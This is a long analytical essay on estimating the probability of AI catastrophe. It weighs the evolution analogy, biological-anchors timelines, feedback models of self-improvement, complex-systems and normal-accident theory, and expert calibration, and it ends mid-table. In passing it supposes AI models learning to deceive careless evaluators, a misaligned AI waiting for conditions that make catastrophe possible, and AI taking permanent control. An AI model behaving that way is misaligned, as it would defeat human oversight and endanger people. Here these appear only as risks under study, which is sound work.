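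To explain why the mechanism matters, Pope imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because its owners, who are insane space clowns, use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers should still worry about fuel tanks exploding, but they can't learn anything about that risk from the clowns' cars.

He does think that AI could improve very quickly, either by helping with AI research or by gathering its own training data, but he expects these feedback loops to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance. He compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expected none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. Methods for reading a network's internal structure might, however, need rebuilding for each new design. He considers AI that repeatedly refines its own training data riskier than AI that helps with research,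 because a model gets its values mostly from data.

Pope instead compares AI training to human learning within a lifetime. The similarities between the two are the starting point of shard theory, which he discussed in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). In this theory, a mind's values are a collection of desires that different situations activate. Such a mind may be less likely to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences.

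People who reject the evolution analogy needn't be optimists. Byrnes, who warned that the optimists rely too heavily on evidence from language models, had argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people will probably design AGI's learning algorithm. He accepts that developers may use an automated search to choose the algorithm's settings, but he doesn't think this supports the analogy, because people would still have designed most of the algorithm and could read it.

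### Answers to Pope

One critic objected that Pope's standard is too strict, because allowing a past case only when its exact mechanism also applies to AI would rule out nearly every reference class, including those that suggest AI is safe. Pope replied that he was objecting to two specific uses of evolution, as evidence of a sudden jump in AI abilities and as a source of lessons about other parts of AI development. His essay is worded more broadly and rules out citing evolution for anything when forecasting how fast AI will develop.

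His history is also open to dispute. Chimpanzees learn to use tools from each other and many songbirds learn their songs from other birds, so what an animal learns is not always lost when it dies. Something else must explain why human culture began to accumulate so much faster. The cause could plausibly be a fairly small change in the brain, such as one that made language possible. If so, a modest improvement in an AI system could also have disproportionately large effects.

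The essay also appears as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where a reader proposed another way a jump could happen. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, became superhuman within days. Language models in 2023 had no equally open-ended way to improve themselves, and the reader expected a rapid takeoff if somebody found one. Another reader replied that the takeoff would be sudden only if researchers went years without a workable method and then found an excellent one, and that earlier progress in AI gives little reason to expect this.

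Companies have since begun training models to reason at length on hard problems, which reopens part of the argument because a model may now think a great deal between updates to its network. One commenter suggested that this is close to the lopsided arrangement Pope had called absurd. Someone more sympathetic to Pope pointed out that developers can reward or penalise the reasoning itself, while natural selection has no access to what an animal has learned. The model also keeps what it absorbed from human writing, whereas each animal starts from scratch.

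The analogy with learning within a lifetime isn't entirely reassuring either. The brain's reward system helps to shape what people want, but people don't only want reward. Many would refuse a drug they knew would give them more pleasure than anything else in their lives. An AI could similarly end up with values that differ from what its developers reward. Pope's comparison makes this look less alarming, because most people still grow up with recognisably human values. But they also grow up with human genes, and it is unclear how far training on human writing can make up for an AI's lack of them.

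Pope's reply seems stronger against the sharp left turn than against the worry about aims. He gives a specific cause for the sudden growth in human abilities and good reasons to think that AI development lacks it. The worry about aims depends only on a gap between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind wants, which learning within a lifetime can also produce.

### How much one case can show

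Yudkowsky has called human evolution the only case we know about. Suppose a forecaster accepts this and wants the probability that a powerful AI will have aims that differ from those its developers trained for. She has one trial in which the aims came apart, so Laplace's rule gives:

$$P = \frac{1+1}{1+2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

She put the probability at 50% before counting the case, so the case doubled her odds. But she is still very uncertain about the underlying rate, with a 90% range from 22% to 97%.

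Natural selection has produced many animals with brains, and none of them seems to aim at spreading its genes as such. If she instead counts 100 of these species as separate trials, her estimate rises to 99%. But the same process shaped all of them, so they are more like repeated readings from one thermometer than independent experiments.

Humans have done extremely well by the standard of spreading genes. There are about eight billion of us and fewer than a million of all the other great apes combined, so it isn't obvious that the human case was a failure. A forecaster impressed by this could count human evolution as a single trial in which the outcome matched what evolution selected for.

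| What she counts | Mismatches | Estimate | Range for the underlying rate (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 0 | 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Human evolution, as a mismatch | 1 of 1 | 67% | 22% to 97% |
| Human evolution, as a success | 0 of 1 | 33% | 3% to 78% |
| 100 species, as separate mismatches | 100 of 100 | 99% | 97% to over 99.9% |
| Human evolution, plus 14 domesticated mammals as successes | 1 of 15 | 12% | 2% to 26% |
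| The same, plus the 134 mammals that people did not domesticate | 135 of 149 | 90% | 86% to 94% |

The narrow ranges in the last three rows come from treating related or doubtful cases as independent and equally relevant. If she thinks evolution resembles AI training only slightly, she can count it as a fraction of a trial. A tenth of a trial would move her from 50% to just 52%. Pope would give evolution a weight of about zero, which would leave her at about 50%.

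A person's starting point also matters. Someone who puts the chance of a mismatch at 10%, with about as much confidence as ten earlier cases would justify, should raise that estimate only to 18%.

A forecaster who has only the evolution analogy to go on should spread her probability widely across outcomes. The analogy is a good reason to doubt that training will almost certainly produce the intended aims, because evolution, the one process known to have created human-level minds, arguably didn't. It gives equally little support to near-certainty that training will fail.

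All these figures concern a mismatch in aims, which is only one step towards catastrophe. The mismatch must also be dangerous, people must miss it or fail to correct it, and the AI must be powerful enough to do lasting harm. If the forecaster puts the combined chance of those conditions at 20%, her two-thirds chance of a mismatch gives a P(doom) of about 13%.

### Biological anchors, a forecast from 2020

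In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also used estimates from biology to forecast when AGI will arrive. Her report treated the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. As Epoch AI explains, there is no single way to estimate how much computation went into "training" a brain, so she weighted six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. She then estimated how soon growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that much computation available.

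Cotra's largest anchor was about $10^{45}$ calculations, an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s.

Yudkowsky thought the method was flawed because he didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that no such shift has happened and that progress has mostly come from more computation, as Cotra assumed. But he thinks Cotra's date was about twenty years too late, and that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner.

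Cotra's largest error was about algorithms rather than biology. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, partly on the basis of six image-recognition models, but it improved by about 200% a year. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. The choice of biological anchors mattered less. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, would barely have changed the forecast.

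Cotra had said that she spent the least time on algorithms, and she later moved her own median estimate earlier, to 2040. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra gave a range of timelines, but it put less than a 10% chance on timelines as short as the median that Alexander considers current. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges that could change over time. The model allowed for huge uncertainty about the brain but too little about progress in computer science.

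## Intuitions from dynamical and complex systems

Cotra's forecast went wrong mostly because errors in yearly growth rates compounded. People who study dynamical systems see this often. A dynamical system is anything whose present state affects how it changes next, such as a pendulum, an epidemic or an economy. Someone trained to study such systems may care more about how strongly each advance in AI speeds up the next than about what AI resembles.

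Feedback means that a system's output affects its later behaviour. A thermostat provides damping feedback because it turns the heating down when a room gets too warm. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker provides reinforcing feedback because each sound comes back louder until it becomes a howl. A system is stable if it returns to its earlier state after a small push, like a marble in a bowl. It has a tipping point if a slightly larger push moves it into a different state for good. For example, a lake can absorb fertiliser for years and stay clear, then turn murky and stay murky even after farmers cut back. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting conditions grow until they change what happens.

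### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting data grows roughly exponentially:

$$e(t) = e_0 \exp(\lambda t)$$

Here $e_0$ is the error at the start and λ is its growth rate. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $e_{\max}$, it lasts for:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}$$

Measuring the initial state ten times more accurately divides $e_0$ by ten, which extends the forecast by only ln(10)/λ, or about 3.3 times as long as an error takes to double. If a forecaster's errors about the AI industry doubled every year, measuring its current state ten times more accurately would extend her forecast by just over three years. Nobody has measured λ for AI development, so this is only an illustration.

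Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, report that useful weather forecasts reach about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days three decades earlier. Starting with data ten times more accurate would extend that by as much as 5 days, which implies that errors double about every day and a half. A further tenfold improvement would probably add less, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones. Zhang and colleagues think the limit is about two weeks, even with a nearly perfect model and data.

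*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that limit. Its researchers used records of the later weather to adjust the starting data until an AI model called GraphCast made skilful forecasts about 30 days ahead, so nobody could have had the adjusted data in advance. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that the adjustments cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average, but cut a different AI model's error by 21% at most. Some of the adjustments may therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. Anyone who tunes a model of AI progress until it matches the past also risks making adjustments that compensate for the model's flaws.

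### Paths and end states

People can sometimes predict the outcome of a process without being able to predict its details. Nobody can calculate where the Earth will be in its orbit 100 million years from now, but astronomers think the planets are unlikely to collide in the next few billion years. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Yudkowsky uses chess to argue that people can expect a superhuman AI to defeat them without knowing how.

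This reasoning works only if most paths lead to the same end. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, but a marble dropped on a ridge could roll into either valley. Two people can therefore agree that nobody can predict the course of AI and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe. One may picture extinction at the bottom of the bowl, and the other a richer version of today's world. Someone who pictures a ridge should be less sure than either of them. Chaos theory doesn't show which picture fits AI, so each person has to judge that on other grounds.

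### Slowing growth and explosions

A simple equation describes how AI might speed up its own development:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^{\,r}$$

$I$ is the capability of AI on some scale, $k$ sets the initial pace, and $r$ is how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Otherwise, the solution is:

$$I(t) = \left[I_0^{\,1-r} + (1-r)\,k\,t\right]^{1/(1-r)}$$

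If $r$ is below 1, capability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. If $r$ is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and capability becomes infinite after a finite time, $I_0^{\,1-r}/\big((r-1)k\big)$. In the table, capability starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.5 per year.

| Exponent | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 9 | 58 | 269 | 1,024 |
| r = 1 | 12 | 148 | 1,808 | 22,026 |
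| r = 1.1 | 18 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | Infinite |

After five years the three cases differ by only a factor of two, which would be easy to miss with rough measures of capability. When capability has grown about a thousandfold, growth is half as fast as at the start if $r$ is 0.9 and twice as fast if $r$ is 1.1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last entry just means the equation must stop applying before year 20.

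The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But the ability of machines to design better machines only shows that $r$ is above 0. An explosion requires $r$ to be above 1, and it may not be if new ideas get harder to find.

### How strong the feedback is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether AI research has crossed that line. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. In their model, it would if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

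The first quantity is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They set this at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5. The third is how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, adds to research effort. They can't measure this directly, but for the three to multiply to 1, each point would have to add about 15%, since 1/6.5 is roughly 0.15.

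Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

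The fourfold figure is probably too high, which supports their conclusion. Their argument is weaker on the return to research. In one estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing that much faster without a matching rise in progress, the threshold is higher than 15%.

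Two of the researchers write in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Other evidence is mixed. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, but spending measures use rather than progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speedup. When METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on an already highly optimised version, they contributed little.

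A forecaster should therefore be unsure which row of the table describes AI research. Her choice of row could change her P(doom) a lot, since rapid growth leaves less time to notice and fix problems. But the equation contains nothing about what AI systems will aim for.

### Why complex systems resist control

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* that neural networks have a lot in common with ecosystems, markets and cultures. All are complex adaptive systems, whose many parts keep adjusting to one another. Attempts to control such systems often backfire. For example, a city may build a highway to reduce congestion, only for new drivers to fill it, and a predator that a park brings in to control an invasive species may also eat native animals.

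Engineers usually make systems safer with reliable parts, separate modules and backups. Steinhardt thinks these help less with AI, because the problems come from how the parts interact. He also argues that complex systems often behave as if they had goals that nobody gave them. Bureaucracies, for example, tend to preserve themselves and grow, whatever their official purpose.

His advice for AI follows from these comparisons. A low dose of antibiotics lets some bacteria survive and evolve resistance, so doctors should give enough to kill them all. Similarly, he would start training an AI with the best oversight available, because a model that first learned to fool careless evaluators might get better at deception as the evaluators improved. He also suggests training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and not building some systems at all.

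One reader objected that Steinhardt's examples mostly show a single attempt at control, whereas a city whose highway fills up can learn from each failure and try something else. The reader also thought the argument nearly circular, since people often call a system complex because they find it hard to understand. Steinhardt accepts that artificial neurons are not agents in the way that drivers and firms are, but thinks that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, and that users and other AI systems form a larger complex system around each model. He says resistance to change and unintended goals are not yet common in neural networks, but expects them to appear.

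His argument is a good reason to expect AI to do things its developers didn't intend. But traffic and culture are also hard to control, and neither has come close to wiping out humanity. To get from poor control to a high P(doom), a person also has to believe that the unintended results would be lethal and hard to reverse.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow summarises the theory of accidents he developed after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In interactively complex systems, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In tightly coupled systems, a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thinks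 serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, though rare.

Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. The danger Perrow describes comes from how failures combine, which makes his point different from the calculation about a system with many independent parts.

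Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Maas's argument that AI is prone to such accidents because it is opaque, acts fast and is built by competing developers with goals besides safety. The computer scientist Dirk Hovy, applying Perrow's framework to AI, expects the coupling to tighten as more algorithms interact directly with each other.

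But Perrow distinguishes accidents from catastrophes. Hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a disaster like the one at Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, yet only one did. The American government counted 17 releases in 20 years with similar potential. Each lacked another condition needed for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning. By Laplace's rule, no catastrophes in 17 releases gives a chance of 1 in 19, or about 5%, that the next release becomes one. Someone who applies Perrow's theory to AI could therefore be certain of accidents and still have a fairly low P(doom). The comparison may understate the risk, though, because a misaligned AI, unlike a gas leak, might wait for the conditions that make a catastrophe possible.

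*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) responds to Perrow by looking at high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with very few serious errors. Dietterich argues that in high-risk work, people and AI must together function as a high-reliability organisation. Perrow is less hopeful. He cites Scott Sagan, who compared Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system, and found that Perrow's explained them better. Still, the system never started an accidental nuclear war, which could be due to good organisation or to luck.

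### Damping, bottlenecks and rivals

Someone who has spent years watching populations level off and markets correct themselves may expect AI to stay within bounds too. One of Steinhardt's examples supports this intuition. For parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people became more careful when cases rose and less careful when they fell, so each infected person infected about one other. This feedback made many policies surprisingly ineffective, but it also helped stop the epidemic from growing exponentially for long.

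*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that positive feedback in AI research doesn't imply runaway growth, because chips, energy, data, experiments and human decisions can all limit it. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that agents have so far mostly picked the low-hanging fruit.

Growth may spurt and then stall if AI can improve only some of the processes it depends on. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve, and any further savings would have to come from the other process.

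Politics can also slow things down. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Steinhardt suggests that AIs could also keep each other in check. If one acquires a dangerous goal, others that don't share that goal may act to stop it. But he acknowledges that competition between AIs might make the whole group behave worse. Competition between companies can also lead them to develop AI faster.

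Damping works only if it acts quickly enough. If something doubles every four months and a government takes a year to respond, it will have grown eightfold by then. Late corrections can make a system less stable, as when someone adjusting a slow shower turns it too hot and then too cold. Delay also slows the reinforcing loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how long a gain in capability takes to produce better research and how fast further improvements get harder. The sceptic's intuition is therefore strongest for someone who expects AI research to hit slow physical steps, such as building chip factories, while institutions respond within months.

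### What unpredictability means for a probability

Feedback widens forecasts and often makes them lopsided. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are equally likely values of $r$. Her uncertainty about $r$ is symmetrical, but the median capability in the table for year 15 is 1,808, while the mean is about 350,000, because one case dominates the average. A forecast that gave only a single "most likely" path would leave out that case.

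A forecaster who expects a tipping point can have a forecast with two peaks. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that damping will limit AI's growth, with a 2% risk of catastrophe in that case, and a 30% chance of runaway growth, with a 40% risk. Her overall probability of catastrophe, or P(doom), is then 13.4%. A second forecaster might also say 13.4% because they think the risk is about that high however fast AI develops. Strong evidence about feedback would move the first forecaster's estimate towards 2% or 40%, but would barely change the second's.

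People can also infer too much from unpredictability. A pessimist may reason that nobody can predict or control a powerful AI, so it will probably kill everyone. Like the chess argument, this reasoning holds only if most possible courses of events end the same way.

Others conclude that the danger is remote. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023) describes the economist Tyler Cowen's appeal to "radical uncertainty". Cowen argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that extinction from AI, like every other imagined future, is a distant possibility. He also thinks destruction is easier to describe than a working future, so people who argue about AI for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

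Scott Alexander, who put the risk at 33%, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty alone can't make an outcome unlikely. If a 100-mile-long alien ship approached Earth, we could list a hundred things it might do, but that wouldn't make the chance of an attack 1%. He thinks someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives another figure must be relying on some further argument.

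Alexander's rule has a problem similar to the one he found in counting scenarios. Someone totally ignorant about AI would have to give 50% each to extinction, a golden age and little change, which adds up to 150%. So ignorance alone can't supply a P(doom). But weather forecasters deal with chaos by giving probabilities, and people can likewise put rough probabilities on narrower questions about AI, such as whether feedback in AI research will cross the threshold or whether anyone could correct a system that misbehaves.

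Some of the dispute is about how to reason rather than about AI. A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* thinks people often disagree about how much "Knightian", or unquantifiable, uncertainty is justified. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* points out that if we were that uncertain about AI's safety, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. By that reasoning, Cowen's uncertainty would count against both Yampolskiy's 99% estimate of the risk and LeCun's near-zero one.

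## How well calibrated people from different fields are

Programmers, biologists and physicists tend to picture AI differently, and it would be useful to know whose picture leads to the best forecasts. A study could test this by asking a large group of people which analogy they rely on, collecting their probabilities for AI events due within a year or two, and comparing the scores across analogies. Surveys of how professions judge risk, and the AI forecasts that researchers have already scored, had other purposes. They are indirect evidence, because a person's field is only a rough guide to the analogy they use. Steinhardt, for example, is a computer scientist who compares AI to an ecosystem.

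### Which scientists worry about nuclear power

*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

Training could explain this, since biologists study what radiation does to cells and engineers study how to contain it. But life scientists also saw more environmental risk overall and were more opposed to imposing risks on people who hadn't agreed to them, an ethical view that a biology degree doesn't obviously teach. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more nuclear risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants.

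*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) describes a survey of biological and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico. Men saw substantially less nuclear risk than women, and differences in scientific training or in attitudes to nature and technology didn't explain the gap. The effects of gender and field were additive. Two fields with different shares of women could therefore differ in their average view of a risk even if their training changed nobody's mind.

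### What scientists believe and what they recommend

Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, asked about a much narrower question: how the risk of cancer changes at very low doses of radiation. Small doses might do almost no harm until they reach a threshold, harm proportional to the dose (the linear model), or disproportionately large harm (the supralinear model).

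The researchers surveyed two groups that were likely to disagree. One group was 872 staff at American national laboratories, two of which work on nuclear weapons. The other was 865 members of a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised nuclear policy. All the respondents had at least a master's degree.

| | Laboratory staff | Union members |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the threshold model most likely | 70.2% | 47.7% |
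| Most common choices for setting safety standards | Linear (43.2%) | Linear (36.2%), supralinear (35.7%) |
| Wanted a stricter standard than their own belief implied | 53.1% | 50.2% |

In both groups, more scientists believed the threshold model than any other, and about half of each group wanted regulators to assume more danger than they believed there was. Fewer than 1% wanted regulators to assume less. This caution is reasonable when a danger is uncertain, but it made the standards these scientists recommended a poor guide to what they thought was true.

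Values helped to predict who was most cautious. Among people who thought the threshold model most likely, those with egalitarian views were more likely to recommend the supralinear model. So were those who disliked imposing risks on others, put the environment ahead of economic gain, or didn't want to leave technical decisions to experts. People's field made little difference, although life scientists were slightly more cautious. Political ideology had no significant effect. Together, these factors explained only about 17% of the variation.

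This is compatible with the earlier finding about life scientists. That survey measured how much risk people saw, while this analysis measured how far people went beyond their own view of the facts when they recommended a standard.

The effect of an organisation is also hard to separate from the effect of a field. Engineers made up 47% of the laboratory staff, while 29% of the union's members were life scientists. Barke and colleagues suggest that scientists may join organisations that already share their views, pick up views from colleagues, or be influenced by their organisation's interests. A survey taken at one time can't show how much each matters. Researchers would need to question students before they choose a specialism and again after they have worked in it for some years.

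It is not certain which group was right about radiation. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2005 that the evidence for the linear model had grown stronger, though some uncertainty remained. If the committee was right, the most common belief in both groups was wrong, and a larger share of the laboratory staff held it.

*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. If so, values could influence judgements about AI catastrophe even more than judgements about low doses of radiation, where researchers at least have decades of data on cancer.

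### Economists, natural scientists and the climate

Professions have also disagreed about climate change. For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 social and natural scientists about the economic damage that warming might do. Their estimates varied enormously, and the gap between mainstream economists and natural scientists was particularly large.

Their usual ways of thinking might explain some of that gap. An economist may picture a market where people find substitutes for whatever becomes scarce, while an ecologist may picture a system with irreplaceable parts. But 19 people are too few to separate this explanation from differences in politics or in who agreed to take part.

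Economists' views have also changed. Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed* describes a later survey of economists who had published on climate-related topics in leading journals. They predicted far more damage than respondents to older surveys had, and 41% thought that climate change was already harming the economy. Training in economics evidently doesn't always lead to low estimates. The increase could reflect new evidence, but economists who are already worried may also be more likely to study the climate.

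### Who goes into AI safety and who builds AI

The same problem affects comparisons between AI safety researchers and other AI researchers. In Field's survey, safety researchers mostly rejected the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, while respondents in industry leaned towards accepting it. They may have learned different things in their jobs, but they may also have disagreed before they took those jobs.

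A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 graduates could go into AI, and 800 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1% while 200 put it at 20%, so the average is 4.8%. Now suppose the worried graduates are ten times as likely as the unworried ones to go into safety, and the unworried ones are five times as likely as the worried ones to go into AI development.

| | Worried graduates who join | Unworried graduates who join | Average estimate in the field |
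|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 40 (20% of them) | 16 (2% of them) | 14.6% |
| AI development | 4 (2% of them) | 80 (10% of them) | 1.9% |

Experts in AI safety and AI development now seem to hold very different opinions, but nobody in either field has learned anything from their work. Anyone who treated the safety field's average as independent evidence of danger, or was reassured by the developers' average, would be counting the graduates' starting assumptions again.

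Selection doesn't make either group wrong, since people may join or avoid the safety field based on how worrying they found the evidence after studying it carefully. Colleagues, friendships and salaries could then strengthen the views of those who join. People who work in AI also learn things about the technology that outsiders don't know, which makes it even harder to tell how much to discount a group's opinion.

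Differences between fields may also depend on what people are asked to predict. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which covers the first three months of the institute's expert panel, reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry or policy. Most of the panel's early questions were about what AI would do and how fast people would adopt it. The nuclear surveys asked how dangerous something was and who should bear the risk, and values can affect answers to those questions more.

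### Four professions and their records

To compare the judgement of different professions, researchers need predictions they can check, because how much a profession worries doesn't show how good its judgement is. They sometimes report a hit rate, which is how often people were right, but calibration also depends on how sure people were. For example, Anna Dreber and colleagues had researchers bet in a market on whether psychology experiments would give the same result when other scientists repeated them, and the market predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly. Someone with that hit rate would be very well calibrated if they had been 71% sure of each prediction, but seriously overconfident if they had been 95% sure.

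Weather forecasters have perhaps the best-known record of good calibration. American forecasters began routinely giving the public a probability of rain in the 1960s. When Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked such forecasts in the 1970s, they found that it rained about 70% of the time when forecasters had said 70%, and the match was similarly close at most other probabilities.

Software professionals do worse. Magne Jørgensen, a Norwegian researcher who studies software estimation, asked them for ranges that they were 90% sure would include the effort a project needed. The true figure fell inside only about 60% to 70% of the time. In one experiment, he and his colleagues asked different groups of students for ranges at confidence levels from 50% to 99%, and all the groups gave ranges of about the same width. The students seem to have given ranges they thought reasonable and paid little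 attention to the confidence level.

In a 1981 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead asked physicians how likely it was that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Among patients given a probability close to 90%, fewer than one in five had it. But missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so some physicians may have given a high number because they thought the patient needed checking.

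Biomedical researchers have also overestimated how reliable their own field's results are. Daniel Benjamin, David Mandel and Jonathan Kimmelman (2017) asked cancer researchers to predict whether other laboratories could reproduce a set of well-known experiments. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the first five did. If each repeat had an independent 75% chance of success, the chance of all five failing would be about 1 in 1,000.

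| Who | What they judged | Confidence | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Whether it would rain | 70% | About 70% |
| Software professionals | The effort a project would need | 90% ranges | 60% to 70% |
| Physicians | Whether a patient had pneumonia | About 90% | Under 20% |
| Cancer researchers | Whether an experiment would replicate | 75% | 0 of 5 |

The table isn't a ranking of professions, because people tend to be more overconfident when they give ranges than when they answer yes-or-no questions. This puts the software professionals, who gave ranges, at a disadvantage. Five experiments are also a small sample, and the same physicians might judge other conditions well.

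### Why some experts learn from their mistakes

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for much of their careers about expert judgement. Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions were often excellent, while Kahneman had documented how often confident experts are wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop reliable intuitions only if their surroundings contain regular patterns they could learn and they get enough practice with quick, clear feedback.

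Weather forecasting meets both conditions, because similar pressure patterns tend to bring similar weather and a forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow will know by the end of the day whether it fell. A programmer may wait months to learn how long a project took, and the client may have changed the requirements by then. A physician may never hear what happened to a patient who went home, and scientists rarely see anyone repeat an experiment exactly.

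Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals can have real expertise in some of their tasks but not in others, without noticing where it ends. For example, experienced weather forecasters at Zierikzee in the Netherlands gave probabilities for wind, visibility and rain in an experiment. These kinds of forecast were unfamiliar to them, and despite their knowledge of the weather, their probabilities tended to be too high in the first year. Their calibration improved in the second year, after they saw their results.

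Even quick feedback doesn't help much if there is little of it. Suppose a programmer gives 90% ranges that contain the answer only 70% of the time. After ten projects, there is about a 15% chance that at least nine ranges will have contained the answer, in which case the programmer will see nothing to correct. At four projects a year, ten results take two and a half years to arrive, while a weather forecaster can collect ten in under two weeks.

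The problem is much worse with rare events. If someone gives each of a series of independent disasters a 1% chance and none happens, it takes about 300 forecasts to cast serious doubt on the 1%. Only then does the chance of seeing no disasters, if the 1% is correct, fall to about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Nobody can check a P(doom) this way, because there will never be 300 chances to test it.

An engineer at an AI company may learn within hours whether a training run has failed, and so become very good at judging training runs. A security expert may become equally good at judging which systems an attacker will break into. Neither gets feedback on predictions about whether a powerful AI will permanently take control from humanity. Their experience could still help them judge individual steps of an argument about catastrophe, especially steps that resemble something they have often seen succeed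 or fail.

### Forecasts of AI progress made in 2022

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against what happened. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, and the answers to 38 were known by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that forecasters had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were scores on standard tests of language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and the fourth was the date when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

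| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
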